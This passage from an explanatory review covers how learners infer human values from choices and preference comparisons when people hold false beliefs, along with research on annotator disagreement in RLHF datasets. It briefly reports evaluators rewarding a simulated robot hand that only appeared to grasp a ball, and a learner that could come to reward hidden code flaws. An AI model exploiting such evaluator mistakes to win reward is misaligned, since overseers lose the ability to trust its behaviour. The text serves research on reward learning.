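The method assumes that the reward stays the same in both environments, which is doubtful if the learner is comparing two different patients. It also assumes that the learner knows how random people's choices are, and that people plan with the true dynamics. The sceptical patient violates the last assumption. This patient halves every probability, and so behaves exactly like someone who trusts the doctor and values a cure at 5, however many drugs the doctor offers. Observing choices in several environments can therefore help the learner separate present rewards from future ones, but it isn't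 enough by itself to separate wants from mistaken beliefs. Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error about the dynamics can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

### Giving people a goal that the learner knows

A learner that already knows what someone wants can infer what they believe from their choices. Suppose the doctor says that a drug works half the time, then offers each patient either 3 dollars for certain or 10 dollars if the next person to take the drug recovers. The trusting patient expects 5 dollars from the bet and takes it. The sceptical patient expects 2.50 dollars and takes the 3 dollars instead. They made identical choices about their own treatment, but their choices here show that they disagree about how well the drug works, provided that both want as much money as possible on average, regardless of risk.

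Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a learning method. Their system observes a person doing several tasks with known rewards and infers the dynamics, or effects of each action, that the person must believe in for their choices to make the most sense. It then uses those believed dynamics to infer what the person wants in a new task. One task usually isn't enough. If somebody is always trying to reach the same square on a grid, the system could explain anything they do by supposing that they think every button leads there. If the target varies across tasks, that belief can no longer explain all their actions.

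Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. In one test, the user moved around a grid of 49 squares but was wrong about what the buttons did. For example, pressing "left" might move them down. The system recovered the user's beliefs more accurately as it saw more tasks. This was harder when the buttons were mixed up differently in different parts of the grid. In another test, the user steered a moving point as though inertia did not exist, an error inspired by experiments on how people think objects move. The system correctly inferred that the user expected the point to stop as soon as they stopped pushing.

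Reddy and colleagues also used the grid to test directly whether a method could learn what someone wants. A standard method that assumed the user knew the true dynamics failed to learn accurate rewards from the mistaken user's behaviour. It succeeded when they gave it the user's beliefs, which their system had learned from other tasks. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

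Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, and each place counted as a separate task. Players crashed often. The system inferred that they believed the game ran more slowly and had weaker forces than it did, because their actions would have made more sense in such a game. It then helped by working out where each player thought the craft was going and choosing the action that would take it there in the real game.

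Each player flew 45 times with help and 45 times without, and the researchers varied which came first. With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often, and chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. Players also agreed more that the game carried out their intended actions, with ratings rising from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had estimated the beliefs used to help each player from earlier players' unassisted flights. They got the same result when they repeated the calculation with only that player's own flights, which suggests that the players shared an error.

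The simulations are better evidence than the game that the method finds people's real beliefs, because nobody knows what the game's players believed. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might look like someone who thought the game was slower. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which could have made the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the true dynamics may find them too complicated to plan with and use a simpler version instead. Whether someone has a false belief or only acts as if they do may not matter much for giving help, but it matters a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to give a patient more information.

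The method assumes that people act almost optimally given what they believe, that their beliefs don't change while they play, and that they pursue the goal they are given. A player who is bored or enjoys crashing would appear to have false beliefs about gravity. The method also assumes that beliefs carry over from the known tasks to the new one. This is reasonable for beliefs about a spacecraft's controls, but someone may be realistic about a stranger's chances of recovering from an illness and much more hopeful about their own.

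### Asking people what they believe

Economists face the same problem when they infer what people want from what they buy, study or save. Cao and colleagues connect it to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people change how they make decisions when a government changes its policies, so a model based only on their past behaviour will predict badly. To predict behaviour under a new policy, economists need to know what people want and what they expect.

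In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that observed choices often fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists commonly deal with this by assuming what people expect, for instance that their expectations are accurate. But if a researcher assumes that school leavers know how much a degree would raise their earnings, someone who turns down university because they underestimate the gain will look like someone who dislikes studying. Manski proposed asking people for their expectations, as probabilities, and using the answers alongside their choices.

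In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. An offer of half doesn't reveal whether the proposer cares about fairness or is selfish and thinks a smaller offer would be rejected. In 2008 the economists Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest studied the game with a large representative sample of Dutch people and asked proposers how likely they thought different offers were to be accepted. A model that used these stated probabilities predicted people's choices much better than one that assumed their expectations were accurate.

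In the treatment example, the doctor would ask both patients how likely they think the drug is to work. If the doctor has told them 50%, the trusting patient says 50% and the sceptical one says 25%. The doctor only needs the probability each patient actually uses, even if it is inaccurate. A badly wrong answer is the most useful, because it shows that a refusal may come from a mistake. One refusal still gives only an upper limit on how much the patient values a cure, so the doctor would also need to see choices about other drugs.

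This remedy assumes that people report their beliefs honestly and that the same beliefs guide their choices. A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest when somebody can check the answer later, but it doesn't ensure that they use that answer when they decide. If a patient ignores odds they know, as one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did, a doctor who trusts the stated probability will attribute an error in reasoning to the patient's values. Asking people for their beliefs may also change how they decide, as it seems to have done with the jurors who first estimated the chance of guilt.

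## What is a person answering when asked which of two behaviours is better?

People who compare two clips of behaviour usually judge what they expect to happen next as well as what each clip shows, so a learner can mistake their predictions for what they want. But clips also have an advantage over ordinary choices as evidence of what people want, because a clip can show the result of an action. A person can then react to the result without having to guess how likely it was.

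### Three ways to score a clip

The usual models give each clip a score and assume that people tend to choose the higher one. The probability of choosing the first clip is

1/(1 + e^−(first score − second score)),

which is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the first is ahead by 2. The models differ in how they calculate the score.

Christiano and colleagues used the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed *regret* in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Regret measures how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. For each action, they take *Q*, the total reward expected from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and subtract *V*, the total expected from behaving optimally from the same point. The sum of these differences is the *cumulative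 advantage*, and regret is its negative. Marklund and Van Roy proposed the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the person's estimate of *V* at the end of the clip, whether or not that estimate is right.

Suppose one clip in the treatment example shows someone taking the drug and stops before the result, and the other shows someone going home untreated. The table gives each clip's score for a patient who values a cure at 10 and the side effects at −3, and who knows that the drug works half the time.

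| Model | Score of a clip | Taking the drug | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of rewards | −3 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage | Sum of *Q* − *V* | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of rewards + *V* at the end | −3 + 5 = 2 | 0 |

Partial return predicts that the patient would pick the clip of going home 95% of the time, despite wanting to take the drug. The other two models predict that the patient would pick the drug clip 88% of the time. These two agree only because the patient's belief about how often the drug works is correct. Someone who thinks it works one time in five would give the drug clip a bootstrapped return of −3 + 2 = −1 and prefer to go home. Regret, as Knox and colleagues define it, uses the true probabilities, so it cannot represent this mistake.

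The models also differ in whether luck affects the comparison. Suppose someone takes the drug in both clips, but it works in only one. Partial return and bootstrapped return are 10 points higher for the clip with the cure. Regret is the same for both clips, because the decision was equally good. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the screen can influence which they judge.

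### Which score predicts people's choices?

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends just before the car crashes, and in the other the car escapes with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip, because the scrape is the only damage that either clip shows, but most people would probably prefer the second.

To test the models, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep loses 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Because the researchers set these rewards, they could calculate each model's score for every clip. They chose a map on which bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is hard to find. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour.

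Fifty people gave 1,812 usable answers, and regret predicted them better than partial return did. Converted from the researchers' measure of error, the typical probability that each model gave to the choice people made was about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The improvement is small, and both models left much about people's choices unexplained. The future did affect those choices, however, since among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that left the van better placed. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial return when simulating people's answers.

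Partial return has another weakness, which would remain even if people followed it exactly. Suppose we add 2 dollars to the reward for every move in the delivery game, turning a cost of 1 into a gain of 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so people's choices between them stay the same. But the van can now earn money by driving around forever, so its best strategy is never to arrive. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show which reward is right, however many we collect. Regret avoids this problem because the change affects which actions are optimal, and therefore how people would choose.

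If people judge by regret and the learner assumes partial return, the learner will mistake advantages for rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. Marklund and Van Roy show that it is harmless if people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct and the dynamics stay the same. The advantage is then the true reward after potential shaping, with *V* as the potential, and this shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies.

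The error is more serious if people judge by bootstrapped return. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, a learner that assumes partial return will learn *V*, up to a constant. They also give a three-state example in which a system trained this way stays in a state on the way to the goal and never reaches it.

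### Someone who thinks the grid wraps around

In Marklund and Van Roy's example of the robot and the treasure, every step has a small cost. Clip A takes the robot to the left edge at a cost of 1, while clip B takes it closer to the treasure at a cost of 2. A has the higher partial return whatever the person believes. But the left edge is a dead end, so A appeals only to someone who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around.

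Suppose the mistaken person chooses A, and a learner given the true grid assumes they judged by regret. Moving left would be a good decision only if something valuable were there, so the learner infers a large reward on the left. A robot trained on this reward will keep pushing against the edge.

If a learner assumes that the person compares clips by bootstrapped return, it estimates both the reward for each action in each state and the person's *V* for the state in which a clip ends. The person's false belief about the edge becomes part of *V*, so the learner can ignore *V* and train the robot on the reward, using the true dynamics.

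The learner can separate the two because *V* counts only at the end of a clip. If two clips end in the same state, *V* cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Suppose one clip shows someone taking a drug as a pill, another shows someone receiving it as a painful injection, and both stop before the result. The choice between them depends only on how much the viewer minds the pain, even if the viewer is wrong about the drug's chances of working.

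Clips that include the result can also distinguish the trusting patient, who values a cure at 5, from the sceptical one, who values it at 10 but makes the same decisions about treatment. Suppose both compare staying ill with a clip in which someone has side effects valued at −7 and then recovers. The trusting patient would rather stay ill, since 5 − 7 is −2, while the sceptical one would prefer the treatment, since 10 − 7 is 3. Neither has to guess whether the drug will work, because the clip shows that it did.

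### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's *Alignment Theorem* sets out general conditions under which this separation works. It connects people's preferences between clips with their preferences between endless futures, including gambles over such futures. Nobody could watch an endless future, but a system that acts for someone needs to know which futures they would prefer. The theorem has two axioms:

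1. *Reward representation*: some reward function describes the person's preferences between gambles over endless futures. They prefer the gamble with the higher expected total reward, calculated with a discount factor that approaches 1.
2. *Alignment*: the person imagines events after a clip continuing according to some policy and some dynamics. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the endless future that starts with it and continues in the way they imagine.

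The person can be wrong about what happens after a clip, but they must imagine the same rules applying after every clip. In what they imagine, the clip's effects must also wear off, so that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the clip ended.

If both axioms hold, some reward function and some *V* together explain all the person's choices between clips as comparisons of bootstrapped return. In any such pair, the reward function alone ranks endless futures as the person would.

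False beliefs do no harm because of where they enter the calculation. Let *m* be the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. We can score each step by how far its reward, *r*, exceeds that average. An endless future that begins with a clip is then worth

sum of (*r* − *m*) over the clip + *V* at the end,

where *V* is the expected total of all later differences from the average. A false belief changes *V* and *m*. The learner can ignore *V*, and *m* is a single number subtracted from every step. Since no future ever ends, subtracting *m* affects them all equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the delivery game, where some routes end sooner than others, subtracting a constant could change which route is best.

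The condition that effects wear off excludes someone who thinks that one decision will leave them either well or ill forever. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states can extend the theorem to some of the excluded preferences. They also assume that people see the state accurately and that watching a clip doesn't change their beliefs. But someone who watched the robot bump into the left edge would presumably stop thinking that the grid wraps around.

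The amount of data could also be a problem. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. Only one of them thought the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that pace 15,000 comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours, for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when the two clips in a comparison ended in the same square, especially when the person's *V* varied a lot between squares.

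The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, but real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy therefore worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. In the table, the learner has unlimited data and knows the true dynamics. "No" means that the learner may learn a reward that doesn't match what the person wants.

| How people really choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
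|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, partly because it includes partial return as the case where *V* is zero everywhere. But if people judge the quality of decisions using false beliefs, none of the three methods reliably removes the mistake. It therefore matters whether people judge decisions or prospects. Knox and colleagues' experiment can't show which they judge, because the participants had learned the rules and the result of every move in the game was certain.

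### Beliefs about what the system can do

What happens after a clip also depends on how well the system will act. A regret-based account assumes that people have the best possible behaviour in mind. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a way to train systems directly on comparisons, assumes instead that people understand only what would happen under the policy they are judging.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people judge clips by what they think the system will be able to do after training. Their formula is the same as for regret, except that *Q* and *V* assume the behaviour the annotator expects from the system instead of optimal behaviour. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from the edge. An annotator who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff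 road, and if the trained car makes mistakes, it may drive off the edge. An annotator who underestimates the car will prefer the longer road, even if the car could safely take the short one. Both annotators may want the same thing, a quick and safe arrival.

To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, the researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group saw a video of a simulated car that obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another saw the car drift across lanes and crash. The control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if done imperfectly, and the other slower, more cautious driving.

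People who had seen the bad driving preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (*p* = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues describe the difference as small (*Cliff's delta* = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the bad driving would have the more cautious preference about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (*p* = 0.229 for bad driving and 0.847 for good driving). The study therefore shows that the two videos had different effects, but not that either one changed people's usual answers.

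The researchers also excluded 113 of the 259 participants for not passing the attention checks, and randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. They used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. This selection came after the videos, so a video could have influenced which people and answers remained, as well as what people preferred.

A crash video might also change people's values instead of their beliefs, by making them care more about safety without changing what they think the car can do. Dandekar and colleagues asked people who had seen a video to describe the car's driving, and GPT-4 rated the descriptions lower in the group that had seen the crash. This suggests that the crash video did change beliefs, but it doesn't rule out an effect on values as well.

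In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues tested how much annotators' wrong beliefs about a system's ability affect its performance after training. The system moved around a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200 each. It made a fixed share of its moves at random, and simulated annotators compared its routes based on what they believed that share to be. The table gives the average total reward after training.

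| Annotator's belief | 0% of moves random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.92 | 1.47 | −3.70 | −7.36 |
| No moves are random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |

The researchers tried four beliefs with each system, and the correct one gave the best result in three of the four cases. The exception was the system that made 10% of its moves at random, where training worked better when the annotators thought the system was perfect. Results didn't always get worse as beliefs became less accurate. A perfect system earned 3.47 when annotators thought half its moves were random, but only 1.71 when they thought 30% were. The simulation shows that overestimating a clumsy system can hurt training, but it doesn't show that a more accurate belief always helps.

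Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from one mistaken belief. Suppose an annotator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, compared with the ideal belief, which is the one that would lead to the best trained policy. The expected total reward after training is then at most

δ/(1 − γ)

below the best that training could have achieved, where γ is the discount factor. In the worst case, the system meets the misjudged state at every step and loses δ each time, for a total of δ + γδ + γ²δ + …. The limit is ten times δ if γ is 0.9, and a hundred times δ if γ is 0.99. The proof assumes that annotators compare single steps and never choose at random, and that the trained policy respects every answer. Developers also can't calculate δ in advance, because the ideal belief depends on how the training will turn out.

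### When people misjudge what the system did

People can also be wrong about what happened in the clip. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

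Lang and Forré propose linking the feedback to what the person believed had happened. If the learner knows that the viewer thought the hand was holding the ball, it can conclude that the viewer wants the ball grasped. They describe each piece of behaviour as a list of features, such as whether a computer program is valid or contains a security flaw. The person's rating is

sum over all features of (amount the person believes is present × value of the feature).

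The system should maximise the same sum with the true amounts. If the learner has the ratings and the believed amounts, it can try to solve for the values, as in simultaneous equations.

Suppose a reviewer values valid code at 2 and a security flaw at −5. They rate several programs, only one of which has a flaw, but they miss it and rate that program at 2. Since the reviewer never believed a flaw was present, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are. They would fit a value of −5, 0 or even 5 for a flaw, so the learner might reward flaws.

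Suppose the reviewer also sees a valid program with a flaw that they notice, and rates it −3. If the learner is told which flaw the reviewer noticed, it can calculate the value of a flaw as −3 − 2 = −5. If it instead treats both flaws as noticed, it has ratings of 2 and −3 for programs with the same features. It might average these to −0.5 and calculate the value of a flaw as −0.5 − 2 = −2.5.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the learner can write every combination of features that actually occurs as a weighted sum of combinations the person believed they saw. People can misunderstand some examples under this condition, but the learner has to know how they misunderstood them, which is a demanding requirement.

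Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that the learner can use a more general model of the person's beliefs, provided that it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the general model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this. A developer who could tell that a reviewer had missed a flaw could instead point out the flaw and ask again. The method would be more useful for ratings that people have already given, or for behaviour that is too complicated to explain to them.

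### Can people learn to answer the question the method assumes?

Developers could also keep the learning method and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people each clip's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate these scores, and changed only the question for a third group. The control groups in the training and wording experiments answered "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

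The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers did | Partial return | Regret | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the scores | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 | 39 to 43 |
| Trained people | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 | 10 |
| Trained people, then changed the game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 | 10 |
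| Changed the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 | 9 |

In every control group, regret predicted more choices than partial return did, which supports Knox and colleagues' earlier result. Showing people the scores had a large effect but isn't practical, because it requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn. Training also worked within the same game. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. The evidence for training and wording is weaker than it appears from the significance tests, because each group had only nine or ten people making about fifty choices each, and the tests count every choice as independent.

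Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people who learned regret found it harder to focus, and were less confident that they could work out the score, than people who learned partial return. The control group's answers were also already fairly consistent with regret, which left less room for improvement.

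Training also changed the question people were asked. Instead of choosing the path they preferred, they chose the one with the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score". These are questions of fact when the rewards are known, and the researchers had taught everyone the rewards. The experiments therefore show that people can learn to apply a scoring rule, but not that the rule would reveal their own values. People trained on partial return didn't fully accept it as a measure of which path was better. They rated their agreement at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret.

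Following the method's assumption more closely didn't always lead to a better learned reward either. After people learned to judge by partial return, the reward learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that judgements based on partial return don't show whether a constant has been added to every reward. People answered the intended question well, but their answers left out information the learner needed.

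Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these models largely disappear in most chatbot training, where people compare single replies. They expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on decisions that take many steps.

One of their experiments could help show whether people judge decisions or prospects. It added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. In the control group, regret predicted 65.9% of choices, while a score combining the rewards in the clip with the van's prospects at the end, much like bootstrapped return, predicted 67.8%. With only ten people, that difference is too small to settle the question. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers had chosen to draw attention to where the van ended up. This wording instead moved people's answers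 significantly towards regret.

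## When annotators' labels go wrong, is the trouble with facts or with tastes?

When annotators disagree about which answer is better, the cause is more often a difference in taste than a factual error. But measuring disagreement reveals only some of the problems with labels, because annotators who all miss the same false claim agree with one another.

### How Cohen's kappa measures agreement

Two annotators who label answers at random will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *a* is the share of items on which they agree, and *c* is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

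kappa = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Like Fleiss' kappa, Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it can be negative. Suppose two annotators each check 100 answers for errors and agree on 80 of them. If each calls half the answers correct, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each calls 90 of the answers correct and they still agree on 80, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is −0.11. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the items belong in one category, which leaves little room to do better than chance.

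For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which larger disagreements count more. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

### Do annotators separate correctness from helpfulness?

Whether an answer is correct is mostly a question of fact, while whether it is helpful is a question of both fact and taste. If people judged facts more reliably, we would expect them to agree more about correctness than about helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement on both. About 1,000 people in the United States scored chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with at least three people scoring each answer. The table shows their agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, at three stages of the work, and how closely each attribute's scores followed the helpfulness scores in the final dataset.

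| Attribute | Kappa at first | After better procedures | After final filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Kappa for correctness was never more than 0.01 above kappa for helpfulness. The average answer scored 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so most scores were close together. That lowers kappa, as in the example where both annotators call 90 answers correct, so the low figures for coherence don't show that people found it especially hard to judge. Judging by the spread of scores that Wang and colleagues report, annotators differed by no more points on coherence or verbosity than on helpfulness.

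The rise from the first stage to the second is partly due to selection. The researchers and their contractor, Scale AI, clarified the instructions for difficult cases, which may well have improved people's judgement. But they also collected up to five people's scores for an answer, kept only the three that agreed most, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In the final stage, they dropped about 10% of the samples because people's helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Altogether they excluded about half of the annotations. Removing scores that disagree raises kappa even if nobody judges any better, and it can remove the score of the one annotator who was right.

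The final filter selected samples by agreement on helpfulness alone, yet kappa rose almost as much for correctness (by 0.078) as for helpfulness (by 0.085). It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. This suggests that people who disagreed about whether an answer was helpful also tended to disagree about whether it was correct.

The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness scores is evidence for the same conclusion. Correctness alone predicts about 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.943²). Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy has become the main difference between good and bad answers, now that nearly all answers are coherent. The correlation was 0.853 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset, but part of the increase may come from a change in method. HelpSteer had one annotator per answer, and using several people's scores removes some of the random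 error that lowers the measured correlation.

Alternatively, annotators may form one overall impression of an answer and base both scores on it. Someone who likes an answer may assume it is true, and someone who spots an error may overlook what is useful in it. The two scores should sometimes differ, for example when an answer is accurate but doesn't address the request. A correlation this high suggests they seldom did, though such answers may simply have been uncommon.

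We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. A study could test this by planting known errors in some answers, then asking one group only about correctness and another only about helpfulness. Balagopalan and colleagues separated their groups this way in their study of judgements about rules. If people who never had to rate helpfulness found more of the planted errors, the overall impression would be the cause.

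### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators per pair. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators preferred different answers, but left out pairs where every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

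The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. The last column of the table, which is not part of their scheme, shows where facts and values could be involved.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What the annotators may disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Mostly taste |
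| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Mostly taste |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | What the user meant |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% | How much the reader knows, and taste |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% | How likely harm is, and how much risk to accept |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Whether the model could have answered |
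| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% | Harm, and how much an answer is worth |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Mostly tone and taste |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Whether there is an error, and how much it matters |

A disagreement could have more than one cause, so the shares in each dataset add up to about 160%. Length was the most common cause in both. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether an answer of 356 words was better than one of 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes, and that developers are wrong to treat it as random error.

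The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are rough. With 50 to 100 pairs from each dataset, chance could easily move the share for errors by seven to twelve points, so the gap between 14% and 24% may be due to chance. The gap disappears when we count all pairs instead of only divergent ones. Divergent pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, and errors played a part in 14% and 24% of them respectively, which is between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

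Annotators can disagree about an error because of facts or values. One annotator may miss a false date that another notices, or both may notice it and disagree about whether it spoils an otherwise good answer. Zhang and colleagues mention both possibilities but count them together. To separate them, someone would have to ask each annotator whether they had noticed the error.

The unclear requests are closer to questions of fact than they look. One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One answer described what such a server is like, while the other played along and displayed a command prompt. Annotators who disagree about these answers may want the same thing but have different beliefs about what the user wanted, which the user could have told them.

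*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. People can accept these facts and still disagree about whether "1957" or "1963" is the better answer. A vote would select one date and make the other look like a mistake.

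In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 requests, most of them about contested matters. Three people saw each request with three possible answers, and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the requests, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people. But people accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result for about 81% of requests, so the 79% isn't evidence that they agreed on particular answers. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which they can't express when they have to choose the better of two.

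### Experts who disagree on principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiring experts solves the problem, at least for technical subjects. Four AI models wrote 360 answers to invented messages about mental health, some written as if by people considering suicide. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

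The raters agreed poorly on all eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between the raters or from error. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and these ranged from 0.087 for how clearly the AI stated its limits to 0.295 for how well it listened. Correctness, which the researchers defined as conformity with clinical evidence, scored 0.204.

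Interviews afterwards suggested each psychiatrist had a consistent approach. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt somebody, and was lenient if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. Expert C stressed cultural context and was the strictest. Explanations people give afterwards can be unreliable, but in one case the ratings support them. Expert C said an answer deserved a high mark for stating its limits only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to avoid posing as therapy and to suggest professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4.

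This part of the disagreement is about values. The experts dispute whether an answer should have to contain the reminder, although anyone can check whether it does. Asking these two questions separately would expose the disagreement over values.

Jafari and colleagues describe the disagreement in general as normative, or about what ought to happen, but some of it looks factual. Expert B worried that a cold answer would make someone close the chat and never try again, which is a prediction that a study of real users could test. The psychiatrists also rated how likely an answer was to cause harm, and their agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation of 0.161. The likelihood of harm is a question of fact, but nobody in the study could look up the answer. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Experts who lack good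 evidence about consequences may rely on their general outlook instead, which makes a difference in belief look like a difference in principle.

The experts also had trouble treating the questions separately. Their ratings of a harm's likelihood and severity had a correlation of 0.914, though a harm can be likely and mild, or rare and fatal. Correctness and helpfulness are similarly linked in HelpSteer2.

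Disagreement was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings were on average about 0.6 points from the experts' mean. It was smallest for answers about ADHD, at 0.46 points. The difference between the suicide and ADHD answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not large.

Three psychiatrists can't represent a profession, and the low intraclass correlations partly reflect differences in how strict they were. A rater who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague lowers the correlation, but would choose the same answer from any pair. Preference comparisons would remove that kind of disagreement. They wouldn't help with Expert C's ratings of how the AI stated its limits, which barely varied between answers.

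### Errors that annotators share

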